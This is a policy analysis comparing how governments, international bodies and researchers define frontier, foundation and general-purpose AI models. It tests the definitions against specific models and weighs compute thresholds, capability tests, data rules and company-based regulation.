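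Laboratories adopted the word "frontier" more directly. The Beijing company Zhipu AI was among the 16 firms that accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework proposes "red lines" for dangers that a developer should never accept, such as serious help with biological attacks, and "yellow lines" as early warnings. It uses the British term "frontier" in its title but addresses developers of "general-purpose AI", the European term.

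The fullest definition comes from the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual meeting the CAC launched in 2014. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Most of the writing group came from Zeng's two institutions and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and foreign organisations such as SaferAI also contributed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* states that its conclusions don't represent the position of any country or institution, so its definition is not the Chinese government's.

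They define frontier AI as the most capable models, whether general-purpose or specialised, and include the agents and robots developers build on them. They deliberately set no threshold for parameters or training compute. The British definition of 2023 covered only models that could handle many different tasks, but this one would also include a specialised model such as a leading program for designing proteins. Whether a model counts also depends on the tools and permissions people give it. An ordinary chatbot might therefore fall outside the category until someone connected its model to a power grid.

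This approach deals with several weaknesses of compute thresholds, including their failure to capture specialised models and agents. It would be very hard to use in a statute, because it doesn't specify how close to the best a model must be, or how to compare models in different fields. It didn't need that precision for its original purpose, which was to assess risks and the readiness of 24 countries to manage them. In that assessment's view, crime, false information and failures of critical systems were the most pressing concerns, and researchers still understood too little about what might trigger a catastrophe.

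### Towards an AI law

China has no general AI law, but scholars have drafted some. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a 2024 draft by a group of legal scholars led by Zhang and Yang, proposed closer supervision of "critical AI". This category included AI in critical infrastructure, as well as foundation models whose compute, parameters or number of users reached a level that the draft left blank. The proposal would have moved Chinese law towards the European approach by creating a special tier for some models, whatever service they supported.

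In July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised to speed up work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree. The news site ifeng reported that the agency repeated the promise on 3 November and also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That cycle includes development, which the Interim Measures exempt as long as the developer offers no service to the public. If the new law put duties on development, legislators would have to decide which models it covered, because the term "generative AI service" would no longer determine that.

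## How other governments and international bodies combine the terms

A government that writes its own law can choose its own term, but texts that governments write together and laws that borrow from other countries tend to use several of the rival terms. Governments writing together need words they can all accept, and a country that borrows from foreign laws has to make their categories fit together.

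### Wording that several governments can accept

By the end of October 2023, G7 members were using at least four terms among them: the American "dual-use foundation model", the British "frontier AI", and both "foundation model" and "general purpose AI" in drafts of the EU's AI Act. The G7 avoided choosing among these in its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published on 30 October. The code is addressed to developers of the "most advanced AI systems", including "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI ...". Because these are only examples, no government had to adopt either term at home. The Bletchley Declaration, issued two days later, uses "including" in the same way.

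For the rest of the code, the drafters shortened the phrase to "advanced AI systems", dropping "most", the main limit on its scope. They gave no date, benchmark or amount of compute for comparison, so a company whose best model ranks tenth in the world has to decide for itself whether the guidance applies. This ambiguity does little harm in a voluntary code, and the governments added that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to implementing it.

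A neutral label also let the governments list very different risks together, from help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves to discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa see the package that includes the code as a promising sign of international alignment. The governments agreed on many of the duties developers should have, but much less on which developers should have them.

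The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a panel chaired by Yoshua Bengio, uses "general-purpose AI" for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. In the first full edition, published in January 2025, the panel said it focused on this kind of AI because it had advanced especially fast and researchers understood its risks less well. The same reasons would apply equally well to "frontier AI", but the broader term suits a review of evidence better because a study of a model remains relevant when a better model appears. The 2026 edition still uses "general-purpose AI" for the technology, but it concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the idea of a frontier now helps select which risks it covers.

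The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has generally written about "AI systems" of every kind. Its definition of an AI system is the basis of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the only binding international treaty on the subject. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the treaty doesn't single out general-purpose models. Eight of the jurisdictions studied had negotiated or signed it, but none took on a duty specific to such models by doing so. The G7 code and the summit texts do single out advanced models, but they are voluntary.

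### What twenty jurisdictions define

Schwab's team studied how governments that host no leading AI developer deal with general-purpose AI. They examined documents published by 30 July 2026 from the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. They identified leading developers by the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law on frontier models, and so used a frontier-model definition to select the sample for a study of general-purpose AI. France and Canada were included because the estimated compute for Mistral AI's and Cohere's models is below that threshold.

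Since the documents use different words, the researchers needed a definition of their own. They combined six features:

- large scale, in parameters or training compute
- the ability to perform a variety of tasks
- training on vast amounts of unlabelled data
- use as a foundation for other AI systems
- advanced performance
- potentially high impact, because of market reach and risk

The researchers recorded a definition whenever a legal text defined a class of this kind in order to govern it, even if the class was narrower, such as generative AI, or the definition lacked some of the six features. They excluded texts that only mentioned "foundation models" or gave them as an example of AI. For each definition, they noted which of the six features it contained and what brought a model into scope: a written description, a number such as training compute, the kind of output, the context of use,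 or an official's decision to designate it. They used Anthropic's Claude to suggest codes for most of the definitions and checked each suggestion against the legal text.

Schwab and colleagues found at least one definition in seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions, all except Peru, South Africa and Switzerland. But only 42 of the 101 documents contained one, and there were 52 definitions in all. "Generative AI" was a defined term in 27 of them, "large language model" in thirteen, "general-purpose AI" in eight and "foundation model" in six. The researchers call general-purpose AI the least used term, although "foundation model" appears less often in their figures. They are right that most governments prefer to define something easier to recognise.

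Just over two thirds of the definitions leave out the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is the core of the EU's term. Eighteen contain none of the six features because they define generative AI only by its output. Only the EU's definitions, taken together, cover all six. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because they built their list of features from the AI Act, among other sources.

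The study puts most weight on the finding that only five of its twenty binding instruments define the class of AI they apply to, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones. This gap is a limited problem because some binding rules don't need such a definition. A Brazilian election rule, for example, can restrict the distribution of synthetic campaign material without defining a class of models, because it regulates what people do with the material. A definition matters much more when a duty falls on a model's developer, and hardly any binding duties outside the EU and South Korea fall on developers.

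Countries that borrow from the AI Act have mostly taken the part that classifies uses as high-risk. None in the study has adopted "general-purpose AI model" by name as a legal class. This may be because a government can impose duties on a local bank or hospital much more easily than on a developer in California. Fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions with definitions cover a model if it fits a description, produces a certain kind of content, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also use a compute threshold.

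### South Korea's three categories

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* notes that the drafters referred to the EU's law, among other sources. The act uses three categories, each based on a different property.

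| Category | What brings a system in | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Use in a listed area, with potential for significant effects on life, safety or basic rights | Explain results, protect users, allow human oversight, keep records |
| High-performance AI | At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, plus two further conditions | Assess and manage safety risks |
| Generative AI | Production of content | Transparency |

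South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), in CSET's translation, lists the areas in which AI can count as high-impact. They include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear safety, transport, hiring, loan decisions, school assessment and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations, and the government can add others by decree. The size of the model does not matter, so a small program that scores loan applicants could qualify. The Korean law firm BKL explains that companies assess their own systems and can ask the science ministry to confirm the result.

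The ministry put the compute threshold in an enforcement decree under the Act. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives only the figure of 10^26 FLOP, which matches California's. But Schwab's team, reading the decree itself, found that a system must also pass tests of whether it is state of the art and how severe its risks are. The EU presumes that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the provider has to argue otherwise. In South Korea the same model falls below the compute threshold, so it is not covered. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would meet the threshold but would presumably fail the state-of-the-art test if competitors' models had since far surpassed it.

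Combining the conditions this way addresses one complaint about fixed thresholds, that they will cover more and more unremarkable models as training runs grow. But it makes the opposite problem worse, because a small but dangerous model can't qualify through its danger alone. The researchers note that Korea has a power to designate models, which might cover such a model.

A system can belong to both classes. A bank that trained a high-performance model and used it to decide on loans would have two sets of duties, which the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes as a source of confusion. The overlap seems reasonable, because whether a model is safe to release and whether a bank treats applicants fairly are separate questions. The names are the real source of confusion. In the EU's AI Act, "high-impact capabilities" put a model in the systemic-risk tier, so they correspond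 to Korea's high-performance class, while Korea's "high-impact AI" corresponds to what the EU calls "high-risk". IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* adds a third label by describing the high-performance class as "frontier models". The Stimson Center also mistakes the threshold for a speed in operations per second. A computer that fast would be a million times faster than the clusters that Biden's order required companies to report.

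It is also unclear who is responsible for a high-performance system. Compute is used to train a model, but the Korean definitions refer to systems. If a start-up builds a chatbot on another company's 10^26 FLOP model, the wording alone doesn't establish whether the start-up, the developer or both must manage the risks. IAPP complains that the Act gives little detail about which companies in the supply chain must meet each requirement. Much of that detail is in the decree, notices and guidelines under the Act, and Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* notes that the guidelines aren't binding.

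Two of the three categories may have been almost empty at first. In September 2025 the Asia Business Daily reported that no model in South Korea or abroad met the compute threshold, although by other accounts xAI's Grok 3 had already passed it. When the law took effect, the government said that no domestic service yet counted as high-impact, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Highly autonomous vehicles might qualify later. That article describes high-impact AI as fully automated, a condition the Act's definition doesn't contain, so officials may be reading the category narrowly. The transparency rules for generative AI were probably the part of the law that mattered in practice for Korean companies.

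### India without a special class

India's strategy documents define general-purpose AI, but the country has no binding category for the most capable models. The only binding Indian instrument in the twenty-jurisdiction study is a set of 2026 rules for online intermediaries. India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines conclude that a separate AI law is not needed yet because existing laws could deal with many of the risks.

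Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) make a different case against organising policy around the frontier in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*. They work at or with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and don't speak for the government. They note that frontier AI has "no single agreed definition". They argue that access to compute is India's main constraint, so public services should decide what a task requires, ask whether it needs AI at all, and then use the smallest model that does the job.

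This is good advice about what India should build and buy, but it gives little guidance on what India should regulate. People in India can use a foreign model that helps with cyberattacks, even if the country's own models are frugal. According to the white paper, India can adopt defences that others develop against such universal threats and concentrate its own efforts on risks peculiar to India. This approach depends on other countries correctly identifying the dangerous models.

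Even without a statutory category, companies aren't always free to ignore the rules. Japan has six definitions, as many as any jurisdiction in the study, and none is in binding law. But an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Suppliers that want government contracts for generative AI must also comply with a 2026 purchasing guideline, which requires testing before release and again after a major model update.

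### Approximate equivalents

People who write standards for companies also combine the terms, because a developer would like one set of safety practices to satisfy several governments, and that requires matching up the governments' categories. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, uses "GPAI/foundation models" as an umbrella term that includes both frontier models and generative AI models. It defines the term with Stanford's sentence about broad data. The previous version mostly used "general purpose AI systems", but Barrett, Newman and colleagues changed the term because their advice is mainly for the developers of models.

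They use "frontier models" for the largest and most capable models covered by the umbrella term. They write that "frontier models" "approximately corresponds" both to dual-use foundation models in Biden's executive order and to the EU's general-purpose models with systemic risk. They also intend their vocabulary to be broadly compatible with that of the OECD and the G7 code.

For voluntary guidance, this is a sensible simplification. If a developer isn't sure whether its model belongs to one of these classes, following the practices anyway takes some time and money but will probably make the model safer. The equivalence is much less useful to a lawyer, because the three categories depend on different facts, even though the best models at a given time may well fit all of them. The Berkeley term mainly concerns how a model ranks against others, and Biden's concerned how dangerous it was. The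 EU's upper tier depends mainly on capabilities, which the law presumes a model has above a compute threshold.

The categories also change in different ways as competitors release new models and algorithms improve, so two terms that were once roughly equivalent can stop being so without any change in the law. Their exclusions differ too. Barrett and colleagues include models used only for research, which they recognise that the AI Act excludes.

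Approximations also get worse when people chain them together. Suppose there were twenty frontier models, of which fifteen were dual-use foundation models and fifteen posed systemic risk under the AI Act. Each legal category would match the frontier list fairly well, but the two might share only ten models, so a third of the models in each would be missing from the other. A reader told that both terms correspond to "frontier model" could easily conclude that they correspond equally well to each other.

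The American part of the equivalence didn't last long. The Berkeley guidance is dated January 2025, the month President Trump revoked Biden's order, and includes a footnote explaining that it was finished before the revocation.

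## The definitions applied to the same models

Five models show where the definitions agree and differ. Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, and GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023. ESM3 is a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in October 2026. The fifth is a hypothetical model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, that only its developer can use. It outperforms every model on the market, including at hacking.

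The table treats repealed rules as they stood, ignores where each developer is based, and applies the relative definitions as of December 2026.

| Definition | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | ESM3 (largest version) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model (Stanford) | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose AI model (EU) | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Depends on its use |
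| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk (EU) | Yes, by presumption | Yes, by presumption | No | Probably | Depends on its use |
| Frontier AI (Britain, 2024 wording) | No | No | No | Borderline | Yes |
| Frontier model (Frontier Model Forum) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual-use foundation model (Biden's definition) | Disputed | Disputed | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Reporting duty (Biden's compute thresholds) | No | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
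| Frontier model (California) | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Covered frontier model (US, June 2026) | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | No | Unknown | Probably |
| Generative AI service (China) | Only in a public service there | Only in a public service there | Probably not | Yes, as a public chatbot | No |

No two of the ten tests give the same five answers.

### Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4

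Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb, six FLOP per parameter per token, puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than two fifths of the American one. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California's law and Biden's reporting rule don't cover it. Although Meta published the weights, the EU's exemptions for open models don't apply to models that pose systemic risk.

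Biden's definition is harder to apply because it depends on how dangerous a model is. In the month Llama 3.1 came out, NTIA found that no current model was more helpful than the internet for making biological weapons. But it called even the much smaller Mixtral a dual-use foundation model, so officials would probably have called Llama 3.1 one too.

OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute. Gupta and colleagues cite an outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model in the EU's upper tier as long as someone supplies it there. When OpenAI notifies the Commission, it can argue that GPT-4 is no longer among the most advanced models. The argument should succeed, but the heavier duties apply until the Commission accepts it. Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, GPT-4 automatically stopped counting as a frontier model, because much better models have been in wide use for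 over a year.

The same table of estimates puts Anthropic's Claude 2 at 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. In July 2023 the White House listed both Claude 2 and GPT-4 as examples of the industry frontier. If the estimates are right, a European regulator using the compute threshold would have presumed systemic risk only from GPT-4.

### ESM3 and the requirement of generality

ESM3 works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. It learned by filling in missing parts of this information, so a scientist can supply some of it and have the model produce the rest. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* reports that the company used the model to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% similar to the closest known one. The company calls ESM3 a "frontier language model for the life sciences", but that label doesn't make it frontier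 AI under the British definition, which requires a model to handle many different kinds of task.

Whether ESM3 is a foundation model depends on how broad "broad data" has to be. Its data covers billions of proteins but nothing else. But other researchers do build on models in this family. BioNTech and InstaDeep, for example, fine-tuned an earlier one to detect dangerous variants of the Covid virus.

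In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the EU should put ESM3 in its upper tier. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that the model could make four of them easier, including designing the pathogen and turning it into a weapon. They base these judgements on the model's documentation rather than experiments, and acknowledge that other researchers think today's biological tools add little to the real-world risk.

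Their legal argument has some support in the AI Act. One recital treats a model as sufficiently general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Annex XIII, which guides the Commission when it designates a model, mentions biological sequences among the types of input and output. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, but only if the model is general-purpose, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 is not general-purpose under the Commission's reading of the Act.

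Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to read "generality" more broadly, because ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fit a structure, label functions and improve a design step by step. These tasks are distinct, but it's doubtful that they amount to a wide range. A weather model that forecasts rain, wind, temperature and storms also does several distinct tasks, and the Commission lists weather models as an example of what the term excludes. If variety within one field were enough, "general-purpose" would cover most large scientific models and no longer distinguish them from ChatGPT. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. That would take longer but fit their concern better, since they worry about what ESM3 might help someone make rather than how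 many things it can do.

They also wrongly attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), by the scientists who built ESM3, gives that figure for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and which EvolutionaryScale keeps on its own servers. By the rule of thumb, the large model must have processed about 1.8 trillion tokens. Even if the small one had processed as many, it would have used only about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a sixth of the 10^23 in the Commission's test for a general-purpose model.

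The correction also matters for Biden's rule, which set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The large version exceeded this tenfold, so its developer would have had to report it, but not the version that a criminal could download and run unsupervised.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

It is hard to tell from what Moonshot has published whether Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The rule of thumb counts only those 104 billion, so Kimi K3 would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 160 trillion. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K3's predecessor was initially trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. With the same amount of text, K3 would have used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just short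 of the EU's threshold.

The further training probably puts K3.1 Pro over the EU's threshold. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes "substantially larger post-training compute" than K3 had, and the EU counts this compute too. California's threshold is ten times higher, and K3.1 Pro is probably below it.

The relative definitions give different results for K3.1 Pro because it is good but not quite the best. On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, put it about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. It therefore meets the definition from Brundage and colleagues, who allow a year, and the Frontier Model Forum's. The British wording requires a model to match or exceed the most advanced ones but doesn't say which capabilities matter, or how many, so whether K3.1 Pro qualifies depends on the test. By Moonshot AI's own figures, K3.1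 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for K3. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

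ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot doesn't want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard is relative to other models. On these figures the released model meets it, while the uncut version would have been the best open model at hacking. Biden's definition depended on what a model could do, so being slightly worse than DeepSeek's model would not have exempted the released model. A model that can exploit four out of five real flaws probably "enables powerful cyberattacks", as in the order's second example. The order also covered models that people could easily modify, so it would have mattered that users might restore the missing skills by fine-tuning the published weights.

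Nobody outside the government can say whether K3.1 Pro would count as a covered frontier model, because the required level of hacking ability is secret.

### A model that stays inside the company

The imaginary model meets California's definition as soon as its training passes 10^26 FLOP. Its developer doesn't have to publish a release report, because it hasn't released the model, but it must report serious safety incidents and, if its revenue is high enough, publish a safety plan. Biden's order would have required reports earlier, when the developer was planning the training run. China's rules for generative AI services wouldn't apply, because the developer offers no service to the public.

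Under the EU's rules, whether a model counts as being on the market depends on what the company does with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. The model isn't essential to a product the developer sells, and its use probably doesn't affect anyone's rights in the EU, so the Commission would have little basis for treating it as on the market. The model probably would count if the developer used it to run its public chatbot service or to choose among job applicants in Paris.

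The hiring example may fall under a different part of the Act. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the Act covers AI systems used internally, with only narrow exceptions, although how regulators would apply this in practice is much less clear. Software that ranks job applicants is a high-risk system even if the company wrote it for its own use. The Act might therefore regulate the hiring tool but impose no duties concerning the far more powerful model behind the trading desk.

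### Why the answers differ

GPT-4 shows how fixed and relative tests differ, since its training compute will always exceed 10^25 FLOP but its rank has fallen each time a better model was released.

Kimi K3 is much stronger than Llama, a model two years older, but may well have used less training compute. To match Llama's compute, K3's main training run would have needed about 61 trillion tokens, four times as many as Moonshot used for K2. A law based on compute could therefore put Llama in a higher class than K3, or put both in the same class.

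Some dangers arise only when models are combined, so testing each model separately will miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model trained on such knowledge. The two together might worry a regulator even if neither did alone. The British definition of 2024 could cover the combination because it includes systems, whereas California's law counts the operations used to train a single model. This problem will grow if developers increasingly run hundreds of small models in parallel.

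### The case for compute thresholds

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that regulators can apply it before there is a model to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends such thresholds because compute is quantifiable and objective and lets governments intervene early. Caputo (2025) adds that researchers could roughly predict a model's capabilities from the size of its training run, which gave regulators time to prepare. Only large companies could pay for the biggest runs, so the rules did not burden anyone else. Even Brundage and colleagues, who define frontier AI by capability, accept that proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

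Supporters' further claim that a number is hard to dispute is only partly true. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company must count the compute it used to generate training data, or the compute used in runs that crashed and restarted. If a model kept learning after release, it would be hard to say when training ended. Their most difficult example is a developer that uses a regulated model to find a better design and then trains a successor below the threshold.

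The Commission has answered some of these questions by counting synthetic data but not failed experiments. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises exclusions of this kind because developers could leave large parts of their work out of the total. American states with the same threshold could also count differently, so a model might be a frontier model in one state but not in another. These are mostly accounting questions that regulators can settle by rule, but a rule for deciding whether a model poses a serious danger would be much harder to write.

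### The case against them

The most serious objection is that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is above every threshold in use. After one year at the slowest rate, it would take 5 × 10^25, below California's threshold but above the EU's. At the fastest rate, it would take 2.5 × 10^24, below both. The range is too wide for legislators to sensibly write a schedule of threshold reductions into law.

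Moonshot's progress is near the bottom of that range. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says K3 used compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and test better algorithms, so restricting compute may slow this progress too. The EU and California don't get this benefit because they only ask developers to report on their models and manage the risks, without restricting compute.

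Distillation makes the problem worse. Maldonado says that pruning (removing parts of a trained network) and quantisation (storing its parameters less precisely) do too. Companies now also routinely distil their own models. For K3, Moonshot trained nine "teacher" models and distilled them into one. Early in 2025 the Commission favoured counting the compute used for teacher models, according to *Practical Principles*, but the Commission's July guidelines leave it out. Counting all of that compute would close the gap for a company that trains its own teachers. It would work badly for a start-up that distils a competitor's model, since the start-up can't know how much compute the competitor used.

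Another difficulty is that none of the main thresholds covers compute used when a model runs, as Ansari notes. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before it answers and does better when it gets more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. His figures don't come from an experiment, but it is well established that using more compute when a model runs can reduce the training compute needed for a capability.

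A legislator could lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP to catch a few strong models, but the law would also cover hundreds of ordinary ones, and regulators have few technical staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry as much about this as about the models a threshold misses.

These objections are strongest against a threshold that legislators treat as a measure of danger. They matter less if the threshold only decides which developers must notify a regulator and test their models, because the largest training runs still usually produce new capabilities that nobody has examined. Ansari likewise keeps thresholds as a first screen. But a first screen misses models like o1-mini, so a law also needs another way to cover them, which California's lacks.

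### Tests of capability and rules on training data

A capability test would measure what legislators care about, and it could cover o1-mini or ESM3 as easily as a giant language model. But it comes too late for the training run, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous results if finding one brings heavy duties. The public still depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models. For example, the evidence on Kimi's hacking skills comes from Moonshot's own test, and a company facing a legal penalty for scoring above 80% might have designed an easier or harder one.

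Results also vary with the time and tools that testers give a model, so a law would have to specify both. Governments can avoid the problem of self-reporting by running the tests themselves, but companies then need to know the standard. ARI, an American advocacy group that was arguing for federal legislation, complained in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria" (ARI 2026). That problem comes more from the administration's secrecy than from capability tests in general.

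Gupta and colleagues would pay more attention to data. They argue that a model alone isn't harmful, and that the risk comes from combining it with particular data and using it for a particular purpose. That data includes what a model receives after training, for instance from a database it searches. Their argument explains how a small model can be dangerous in one field. Biden's lower threshold for biological sequences followed a similar logic.

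Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data lowered its score by 9.5 percentage points, but the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3. This is presumably because a model that is good at ordinary programming can work out a lot about breaking programs. A rule against training on hacking manuals would therefore have had a modest effect, and it would have made the model less useful to people who defend software. Rules on data look more promising where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and hard to infer, as it may be for some pathogens. Even there, somebody has to decide which data is dangerous, and publishing a list of it would help people who want to misuse it.

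### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose defining a law's scope by the developer instead of the model, in a paper they wrote shortly before Ball joined the White House's science office. Their sample text would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Medicines, by contrast, change slowly, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

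This approach deals best with models that a company doesn't release. The developer's duties depend on its spending, whether or not it releases anything, and a regulator can examine risks that no single model creates. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples include a company that fails to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies and an employee who sabotages their company's safety checks. Spending is also easier for legislators to follow than changes in training methods. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act already adopts part of this approach by using spending to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

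A $1 billion spending threshold does less for the other cases. A company that fine-tunes Kimi's published weights to restore its hacking capabilities would spend far less than that, and the developer of a model like ESM3 very probably would too. If algorithmic progress makes dangerous models cheap, a spending threshold will miss them for the same reason a compute threshold will. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly accept this, since they want company-based rules to have priority without excluding rules about models or uses.

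Their proposal also has a definition problem. To know which spending counts, a company has to decide whether it is training models on "extensive, diverse datasets" to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks". Those phrases are no more exact than Stanford's "broad data" or the EU's "wide range of distinct tasks". The vagueness matters less here, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on large language models can hardly deny that it is training such models. It would matter for a pharmaceutical company that spends as much on protein models.

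Lawfare reports that the American executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, a government-supervised industry body whose rules would have the force of law. All "frontier AI developers" would have to follow them, so the organisation's founders would first need to decide which companies those are.
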